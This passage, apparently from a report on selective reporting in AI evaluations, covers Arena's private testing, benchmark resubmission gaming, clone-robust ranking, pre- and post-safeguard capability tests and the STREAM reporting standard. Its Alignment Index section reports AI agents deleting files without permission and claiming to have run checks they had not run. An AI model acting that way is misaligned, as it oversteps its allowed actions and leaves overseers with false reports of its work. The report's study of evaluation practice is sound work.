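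Arena also prohibits developers from testing one model and releasing a different one, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. A developer can list a model shortly before launch if it lets Arena's visitors chat with the model openly and publicly promises to release it within two weeks of the score. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

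But the rules require this written confirmation only for early releases of this kind, not when a developer tests a variant anonymously and launches it later. Developers may also choose the system prompt for a test of a public model, and the rules don't require them to publish the prompt or use the same one in their product.

The only numerical limits on private testing apply to the site as a whole. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants could therefore take part in up to 80% of battles, and one company could own most of those variants.

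### The auditors' five recommendations

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes:

1. Publish every score permanently, including the scores of private variants.
2. Set a public limit on private variants, for example three per developer at any one time.
3. Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the bottom 30% of each group.
4. Choose battles that reduce the uncertainty in the ranking, instead of showing the leading models more often.
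5. List every model that the site has retired.

Arena has adopted the fifth proposal, but its April rules contain none of the other four. The table compares the auditors' main proposals with Arena's existing rules.

| Rule | Luck | Fit to voters' taste | Withheld results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary label (Arena) | Warns readers about it | No effect | No effect |
| No stopping a public test (Arena) | Prevents a stop at a lucky moment | No effect | Prevents withholding, but only for public models |
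| Publish every score (auditors) | Lets readers estimate it | No effect | Ends withholding on the site |
| Three variants at a time (auditors) | Reduces it | Reduces it a little | Leaves fewer results to withhold |
| Battles chosen to reduce uncertainty (auditors) | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |

Publishing every score would be the most effective remedy for withheld results. "The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that there is "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting some developers disclose selectively, and readers gain nothing from it. But developers have commercial reasons to keep scores private, since a permanent public list of failed prototypes would interest their rivals. If every score were published, some companies would probably test on their own paid panels instead, where outsiders would see nothing. Arena could avoid much of this by publishing the private scores after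 a delay of some months.

The limit of three variants is harder to defend. If a developer's variants are identical, testing three instead of 27, at 3,000 votes each, reduces the expected luck in the best score from 12.7 points to 5.4. But if the variants' true scores have a spread of 25 points, the best-scoring of 27 would have a true score 48.4 points above the average variant's, plus 3.1 points of luck. The best-scoring of three would be only 20.5 points above the average, plus 1.3 points of luck. The limit would then remove about 2 points of luck, but users would lose 28 points of real improvement unless the developer had another good way to choose a variant.

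A limit on simultaneous tests is also easy to get around, since a company can test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. To limit selection, an operator would have to count all the variants tested for one release. But the auditors also want the limit because companies with many variants collect a large share of the voters' prompts, and it does help with that.

A rule that retires equal shares of each group would also be mainly about access to data. It could produce odd results, because a proprietary model in the bottom 30% of its group might be better than many of the open models that stayed.

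These rules do little about variants that suit Arena's voters unusually well. To limit their advantage, an operator can publish separate rankings for different tasks and users, or use style control, which adjusts scores statistically for features such as answer length. Style control can reduce the reward for long, heavily formatted answers, but it adjusts only for features the operator has thought to measure.

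### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

A related problem with fixed-question benchmarks is that developers can learn about the hidden answers from their scores. The best-known case involved ImageNet, a test in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers could send their software's answers to a server that returned the error rate, but the organisers allowed only two submissions a week.

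In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly better than Google's 4.82%. The following month, the organisers announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. They asked the team not to submit again for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

Baidu's lead was 0.24 percentage points, which luck alone would probably not have produced. With 100,000 test images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of 0.066 points. The best of 200 equally good models would look better than it was by about 2.75 standard errors, or 0.18 points, and by less if the models tended to fail on the same images. But a team that sees its scores can also use each one to design the next submission, in addition to picking the luckiest model.

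A few months earlier, a paper on machine-learning contests by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had shown how much damage this can do. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing submits 200 random answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half will score above 50%. The contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept sheets beat chance by only about 1.3 percentage points on average, but the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet would score about 60% on the leaderboard and still get only 50% on new questions.

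Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder. The operator chooses a step size and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's score on the hidden answers, but don't reveal it yet.
2. If it beats the contestant's best published score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it.
3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

With a step of 5 points, the contestant's first random sheet would almost certainly receive a published score of 50%. A later sheet would have to score above 55%, more than three standard errors above chance, to change that. There is a better than 80% chance that none of the remaining 199 would score that high. In that case, the contestant would see 50% every time and couldn't tell which sheets to keep.

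Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's published best score stays close to the true best even if contestants choose each submission in response to the last reply. For k submissions and n questions, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so a contestant gains very little by making thousands of them. The Ladder's main disadvantage is that it hides small improvements. A developer with a published score of 70% could improve its model to 74% without any change on the board. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that hides less because it sets the step from the data, at roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions.

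The Ladder is less useful on Arena. Each variant receives its own votes on new prompts, so developers have no fixed set of answers to discover. They can still learn from repeated tests what Arena's voters like, but a variant that suits those voters better really will win more battles, enough to pass any reasonable step size. Operators of fixed benchmarks should consider the Ladder, or at least limit how often they report exact scores.

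### Copies help even when every score is public

Even if Arena published every score, a developer could benefit from entering several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues prove this for a developer that wants to have the top model in some ranking, such as the best open-weight model. If its model has a real chance of coming first but the developer is not certain to win, entering another copy increases the developer's expected benefit, provided the board has enough models and enough votes for each pair of models.

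A copy of a model gives the developer another random draw of votes. It also adds a competitor, and the votes from its battles change the estimated scores of all the other models. This change can help or hurt the original model, but Hays and colleagues show that it is small on a large leaderboard with many votes.

In the simplest example, ten developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good, so each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer instead enters ten copies of its model, it has ten of the 19 entries, and its chance rises to 53%.

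The advantage comes from the limited number of votes. It doesn't depend on a flaw in the scoring formula, because the theorem assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. As votes accumulate, the order of the models becomes more certain, and fewer models have an unclear chance of winning.

Hays and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating votes, treating Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. They added between one and five copies of a model and recorded the best rank any copy reached. On the boards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, some models gained around eight places on average from a single copy. The gains on the main text board were much smaller because it had more votes.

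Models near the top and bottom of each board gained little from copies, partly because fewer models there have nearly equal scores. Copies are therefore a bigger problem when a company advertises a middle rank on a specialised board than when companies compete for first place overall.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that extra entries of one model can shift the ranks of other companies' models as well as its own developer's. An operator should therefore look for duplicates no matter who submits them.

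### You-Rank-We-Rank

Operators can't easily ban copies of a model, because a developer could make trivial changes to each one. Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without identifying copies. Each developer must rank its own models, and the operator then corrects each model's score to the lowest measured score among that model and all the models its developer ranked above it.

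Suppose a developer ranks its three models A, B and C from best to worst, and a rival has one model with a score of 1486.

| Model, in the developer's order | Measured score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1480 | 1480 |
| B | 1492 | 1480 |
| C | 1465 | 1465 |

By measured scores, B would be in first place. After the correction, B can't score higher than A, so the rival comes first.

If A, B and C were copies of one model, the developer would have had to put one of them first without knowing which would get a lucky score. The developer's best corrected score is always that of the model it put first, so the other copies give it no extra chance of a lucky result. The copies can still affect the ranking slightly as added competitors, which is why Hays and colleagues call the method approximately clone-robust.

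In simulations of You-Rank-We-Rank, submitting copies produced almost no gain, although a few models still rose by up to two places. The ranking also became more accurate, as measured by how many swaps of neighbouring models it would take to turn it into the true ranking. When developers ranked their own models correctly, You-Rank-We-Rank needed fewer swaps on all six boards, often dozens fewer.

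The protection against copies works for any order the developer submits, but the accuracy depends on that order being roughly right. If B is truly 12 points better than A, its corrected score will stay too low no matter how many votes it gets. Hays and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the developers' rankings. You-Rank-We-Rank was more accurate than the current method at most levels of error, and less accurate only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models on the board.

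Developers also have a reason to rank their own models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one, and only the open-weight model has a chance of leading a ranking. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open-weight model's corrected score, so the company may put the open-weight model first. The operator can remove this incentive by correcting scores separately within each ranking, so that the closed model's score has no effect on the open-weight ranking. However, two models could then appear in opposite orders in the general ranking and a specialised one.

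Another version ignores the developer's order when two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. This would eventually correct an honest mistake, but it might take a long time because the intervals have to be wide enough to hold for all the models at once. On a board of 300 models, with a 5% overall chance of error, A and B would each need about 80,000 votes before a 12-point gap separated their intervals.

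The method puts companies with many similar models at a disadvantage. If a developer enters ten equally good models with 3,000 votes each, the one it ranks last receives the lowest of the ten scores, which is 9.8 points too low on average. A company with a wide range of products would reasonably object to that.

You-Rank-We-Rank is also designed for models that are all submitted at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter copies one at a time and rank each new one above the last until one did well. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work, and Arena would need to solve it before adopting the method.

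The method doesn't reveal withheld results, because it assumes every entry is public. But it works well with private testing. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers could use private tests to put their models in the right order, provided the public scores came only from new votes.

### A public submission log

A submission log would deal with withheld results directly, and Arena already has the records to create one. The log should list each variant's developer, test dates, votes and score, whether the developer released it, and under what name.

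The log also needs an entry for each withdrawn variant. Arena sends results only after a variant has enough votes, but it also shares conversations from private tests, and a developer could guess from these that a variant was doing badly. If the log left out unfinished tests, the developer could easily keep a poor variant off the record by withdrawing it early.

The operator can choose how much to publish.

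| What the log contains | What readers can do with it | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variants behind each release | Check whether a lead would survive that many tries | Very little |
| Every score, without codenames | Estimate how much luck raised the winner's score | How far apart its candidates were |
| Scores, codenames and dates | Compare the log with battles that outsiders have recorded | The timing of its development work |

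The hypothetical model Heron 3 has eight variants with 3,000 votes each. A reader who knew only the number of variants could calculate that luck added at most about 9 points to the winner's score on average, which is how much it would add if all eight variants were identical. A reader who had all eight scores could lower the estimate to about 5 points.

An operator that meets resistance could start with the number alone and add the scores later.

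The most obvious drawback of disclosing private tests is that rivals could see that a company had tested many variants in one month and infer that a launch was near. Arena could prevent this by delaying disclosure until the launch, or by six months if the company releases nothing. Developers would also lose less secrecy than they might claim, because anyone who votes often enough can already see the codenames, and the auditors attributed most of the ones they found to a company.

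The log could also make a company that tested 27 variants look dishonest beside one that tested two, even if the first company was only developing its product carefully. Showing the number of variants next to a score based only on new votes would help.

Some developers might try to hide tests by entering models through a subsidiary or contractor, much as the Baidu team used extra accounts on ImageNet. This would be harder on Arena, which knows its larger customers. Arena could require each developer to declare related entries and remove its models from the board if the declaration was false. An operator can do this quickly, without a court or regulator.

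A log can't include tests that developers run elsewhere. It also wouldn't stop developers from tuning models to the taste of Arena's voters, although the scores would show how much a company's variants differed in their appeal to those voters.

### Who gains from private testing

LMArena argues that early feedback benefits both developers and users. This argument is good if a company's variants really differ in quality, because the winner is then much better than the average variant.

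Unlimited private testing benefits large labs most, however. Producing dozens of variants of a large model takes money and computing power, so a small lab gains little from being allowed to test them all. Private tests also use up volunteers' votes that could make the scores of public models more precise. Because no battle may include two unreleased models, testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each takes 81,000 battles.

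This is a reason to share testing capacity more openly, but not to end private testing. Arena could guarantee every developer a few private tests for each release and publish how it allocates the rest, so that outsiders could tell whether small labs wait longer than large ones.

### Arena's income from the companies it ranks

The Next Web reported that Arena's income from paid evaluations reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the rate in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

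Reuters reported in January that Arena's valuation had tripled to $1.7 billion in about eight months. In October, the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Sacra reports that Arena charges for evaluations by the number of battles, votes and prompts used. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, which gives it a conflict of interest in setting limits on testing. Its leaderboard rules don't specify whether developers pay for the anonymous tests they describe. If developers do pay, a limit on variants would directly reduce Arena's income. Even if the tests are free, strict rules could annoy the companies that buy its other evaluations.

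Arena says that nobody can buy a place in its ranking. When the project became a company, it promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to a summary by the technology podcast Latent Space, Arena's chief executive said that the public leaderboard is a charity and that developers can't pay to add or remove a model. In *New Product*, the announcement of its paid service, LMArena promised to score every public model by the same method and said that the public leaderboard would remain free.

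There is no evidence that Arena has broken these promises, and it has a strong reason to keep them, because its evaluations would be worth little if people thought companies could buy a higher rank. But the promises cover only how Arena scores public models, so it could keep them all and still let customers test any number of private variants and publish only the best. Stricter rules would mostly benefit readers, who don't pay Arena.

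Arena could reduce its conflict of interest by naming the ranked developers that are also customers and by giving an outside group a say in changes to the leaderboard's rules. It could also let an independent auditor see its customer list and complete record of private tests. The auditor could then check whether paying developers receive more tests, shorter waits or more battles than others.

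## How selective reporting works when the favourable result is a low score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm. Developers usually gain from a low score, because a high one may delay a launch, require expensive safeguards or attract regulators. They publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. If a developer includes only its most reassuring results, the published scores will be too low.

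### Under-reported side effects

Drug companies also want a low number when they report side effects. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared published information on side effects with unpublished information from manufacturers, regulators, registers and other sources. The most useful of these studies compared journal articles with unpublished reports of the same trials. Across these comparisons, a median of 46% of the published documents contained information on side effects, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones.

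Eleven studies counted the side effects in both versions. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of them, with a range of 43% to 100% across the studies. Some of the missing events were serious. In 18 of 24 comparisons of specific events, such as deaths or suicides, the unpublished documents contained more cases than the published versions.

Golder and colleagues warn that their evidence may suffer from publication bias, because a study that finds a large gap is more interesting to publish. Most of the studies also covered only one drug or class of drugs. But the gap is wide and consistent enough that neither problem is likely to explain it. Missing data also affect the reviews that doctors rely on. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 322 systematic reviews, 79% of which lacked full data on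 the main harm.

Golder and colleagues also compared 20 meta-analyses with and without the unpublished data. Reassuringly, most of the analyses reached much the same conclusion about whether a treatment raised the risk once they included the extra data, and 15 of the estimates became more precise.

One possible reason is that articles leave out side effects in both groups of patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a seizure, compared with 10 of 1,000 on a placebo, and the article reports only half the cases in each group. The drug still appears to double the risk, but a doctor would think seizures were half as common as they are.

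Developers usually compare a model's dangerous-capability score with a fixed threshold, and a score that is too low can wrongly place the model below it. This can happen even if every developer understates its models' capabilities by the same amount, although readers could then still tell which model was the most dangerous.

### When a frightening result helps the developer

Customers want many of the capabilities that make a model dangerous, whereas no patient wants a drug's side effects. A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find and fix its weak points. Anthropic treats faster AI research as a risk, but it is also a selling point. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, which an investor could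 easily read as an advertisement.

A developer might also exaggerate a danger to attract attention or to support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which result would benefit the developer most. In many cases, that is probably an impressive score just below the threshold that would require new safeguards.

### The choices that lower a score

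A developer can lower a reported score without falsifying anything. It can put less effort into elicitation (drawing out the best performance a model is capable of), or it can test a weaker checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training).

| Choice | How it can lower the score | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Test an early version and release a more capable one | Which version the developer tested, and what training followed |
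| Safeguards | Leave them on and count refusals as wrong answers | The refusal rate, and the score with safeguards off |
| Elicitation | Allow one attempt, few tools or little time | The number of attempts, the tools and the time or computing budget |
| Tests listed | Leave out the tests with the most alarming results | Every test the developer ran |
| Threshold | Raise it after seeing the score | When the developer set it, and any later changes |

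These choices can change the score substantially. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of the questions on a chemical weapons test but refuses a random 40% of all the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 42%. A user who finds a way around the refusals can still get correct answers to 70% of the questions.

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a hacking task. With one attempt it scores 20%, but with ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The 89% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying and can tell when an attack has worked.

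A developer can also benefit from luck by repeating a test and reporting the lowest score. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the developer runs the test ten times with fresh questions, the lowest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 5.4 points, too low, by the same calculation as for the best of ten identical variants. The developer would then report about 44.6%. If the threshold for concern were 45%, a single run would have a 7% chance of falling below it, but at least one of ten runs would have about a 51% chance. The average of all ten runs would have a standard error of only 1.1 points.

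Reusing the same questions would reduce the effect, because the runs would share much of their luck.

The average is not always the right figure to report. If the ten runs used different prompts, the best prompt may show what a skilled user could get from the model. That prompt's score will be somewhat too high because of luck, so the developer should test it again on new questions and report the second result.

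Any of these choices can be innocent. For example, a test that takes weeks may have to start before the final checkpoint exists. A developer that could have picked a low score did not necessarily do so. Documenting selection requires comparing everything the developer found with what it published, as researchers did with the antidepressant trials. No such comparison appears to exist for dangerous-capability evaluations. The evidence from Arena is also incomplete, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores.

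### Tests before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had disclosed about their models and argued that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards.

The test without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do after getting past them. People can get past safeguards by using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them), by fine-tuning the model or by stealing its weights. The test with safeguards shows whether the safeguards work. Some developers teach a model to refuse alongside everything else it learns, so a version without safeguards may not exist until the developer makes one for testing.

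| Developer and models | Tested without safeguards? | Tested with safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, using a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Yes, but without exact refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

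Google's omission mattered because its customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta published only one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, stating that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities".

Vague labels were another problem. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how many questions the model still refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests kept refusing requests.

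Outside testers could not supply the missing results. Bowen and colleagues found that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute had mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they had little access to other versions.

The review documents what was missing from the developers' reports, but not why. Google may have tested Gemini without safeguards and kept the results private, or it may never have run the test.

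In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues also summarise a small case study they ran. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

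| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Both tests were needed to show that GPT-4o combined the most knowledge with the weakest safeguards, and that o1 would become a greater concern if someone got past its safeguards. The knowledge test alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and the refusal test alone would have made o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

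The case study's result also depends heavily on the threshold. Bowen and colleagues counted a model as highly capable if it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly, a figure they describe as arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that threshold but would have been above one of 50%. The test is also only a rough proxy for danger, since answering chemistry questions is much easier than making a weapon.

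Some developers now disclose much more. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These disclosures were against its interest, which is some evidence that it does not publish only good news.

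*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, but the praise assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that assumption, however long Anthropic's report is.

Outside evaluators also have better access than they did in early 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Developers also face new legal duties and a reporting standard called STREAM. But nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 review, so it is unclear how many developers now report tests both with and without safeguards.

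### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's evidence supported its conclusions. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined the argument with the help of material that Anthropic had not made public, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

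METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May. The second accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its report. METR included an appendix on the differences, which let readers compare the two versions.

Anthropic rated the same risk as "low" in August. According to ai.rud.is, the company was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure how much they had improved. Benzinga reports that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

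METR reached a different view after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. In its separate November review of the August report, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

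Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period. If more staff and computing power alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast, AI would have to account for a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7, to explain a doubling. METR's estimate therefore does not prove Anthropic's "twice as fast" statement wrong, but METR had seen the internal evidence when it judged the overall account too low.

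Other outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could accelerate other developers, which is plausible because details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

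METR handled redactions well in its earlier study of four companies. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can tell from such a statement whether the public evidence is enough to support the findings, even if they cannot see what is missing.

Important evidence in the November case is missing from the public record, but this does not show that Anthropic withheld it because it was unfavourable. METR was free to publish a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic's, so the redactions did not hide the direction of the disagreement. Days later, in an amended securities filing (November 2026), Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

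### What a null result can rule out

Developers may also reassure readers by reporting that a test found no significant difference between people who used a model and people who did not. A small test can easily miss a large difference, so readers need to know how big an effect the result rules out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI (77 people). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that modelled making a virus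 from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

At that level of confidence, the trial rules out AI making success more than 2.6 times as likely, but not twice as likely. If 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, the result is compatible with success rates with AI of about 2% to 17%.

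The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, with the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

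Other results were more favourable to AI.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The last difference was statistically significant, and the AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped a little, but the trial was too small to establish this.

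A developer could quote the first row as evidence that AI is harmless, and a critic could quote the last as evidence that it is dangerous. Readers can tell which result was meant to be the main one because Hong and colleagues preregistered it. They also disclosed that they had lowered the amount of virus required for success from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per millilitre. They made the change after the trial ended but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

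A developer that wants to claim a model gives no meaningful help should state in advance how large an increase it considers acceptable. The claim would hold only if the whole interval fell below that limit. Hong and colleagues' result would meet a limit of three times the normal success rate, but not twice. Meta's statement about Llama 3.1 gave no such figure, so readers could not tell how large an uplift its tests would have detected.

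Even a precise null result would apply only to similar users and models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A more skilled user might have got more help, and developers have released much stronger models since the trial.

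Concern about misuse can also bias the public record. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial before authorising publication. The precaution was sensible, but if boards like this approve reassuring results and block alarming ones, published studies will make AI look safer than it is. There is no evidence that this board did so.

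### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks models by how reliably they behave as agents. Users give the agents real work, such as writing code or researching a question, and the index measures failures such as taking unauthorised actions or claiming to have finished unfinished work. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

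Fewer failures give a developer a higher, and therefore better, score on the index. When failures are rare, luck can easily affect the count. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants that each delete files without permission in 2% of sessions. With 1,000 sessions each, the average variant would have 20 failures, but the variant with the fewest would typically have 13 or 14. The first version of the index averaged about 3,300 sessions per model. With that many, the variant with the fewest failures would have about 55, compared with an average of 67.

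Developers may be able to test models privately for the index, because Arena's policy on private tests also covers how it picks models for agent sessions. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which also ranks models using agent sessions, labels Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen as preliminary. This label marks models tested before release, so unreleased models probably appear in agent sessions.

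It is unclear whether Arena calculates alignment scores for private variants or shares them with developers. If it does, a developer could choose the variant with the fewest recorded failures for submission to the Alignment Index, but there is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

Arena also decides what counts as a failure, which can affect the scores. On 12 October, it revised a separate measure of how reliably agents use the command line. The old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. An AI judge now identifies failures, and many models' scores changed as a result. The choice of judge may also matter, because Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers.

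Arena announced the revision, applied it to every model and promised to publish recalculated past scores. That is very different from a developer changing the threshold for its own model after seeing a result. For the Alignment Index, Arena could protect against lucky private tests by scoring each model only on sessions held after its release.

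## Writing and checking a dangerous-capability report

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They wrote the standard for benchmarks. Much of it would also suit tests of hacking ability, but they warn that it is not enough for trials with human participants.

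A grader gives 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each STREAM criterion. A report gets half a point if it includes everything listed as the minimum, and the full point if it also includes all or most of the details listed for "full credit". Details the developer published only outside the report don't count. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it gets full points on all 28 criteria.

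### The criteria that expose selection

Eight of the criteria bear most directly on selective reporting.

| Topic | Minimum (half a point) | Added for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would count, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether one was identical to the released model, and whether safeguards were complete or reduced | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's |
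| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't try |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, supporting software and method of sampling answers | Exact settings, limits on time and text, and how testers developed the prompts |
| Runs | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs behind the score |
| Other conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures, or a reason for not testing other conditions |
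| What would change the conclusion | The results that would have led to a different risk rating | Whether the developer registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party |
| Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them |

The standard comes with sample text about invented models, and the numbers show why other conditions matter. In one passage, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. Another passage gives these results:

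| Setup | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1% to 52.5% |
| More supporting software | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.3% |
| More software, higher resource limits and the best of five attempts | 63.7% | 58.9% to 68.5% |

Suppose both passages describe the same test. A developer that published only the first row could declare the skill absent. The third row is above 60%, so the developer would have to investigate further.

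A developer can satisfy some criteria without doing the work. To get the full point on registration, it only has to state whether it registered its interpretation, and "no" is an acceptable answer. STREAM deliberately grades the reporting, not the testing, so readers should look at the answers behind a high total. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which grades companies' safety policies, has the same limitation, because a company can score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

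STREAM also has a gap that matters more for selection. Graders assess only the tests that appear in the report, so if a developer ran twelve tests and published five, the other seven don't affect its STREAM score. Similarly, the criterion on the number of runs covers only the runs behind the published figure. A developer that ran a test ten times and reported the lowest score could truthfully state that the figure came from one run.

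### Asking about unreported tests

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address this gap. Their June 2026 project combines an online database of evaluation results with a checklist for evaluators, which they drew from a review of 52 papers. The checklist includes these questions:
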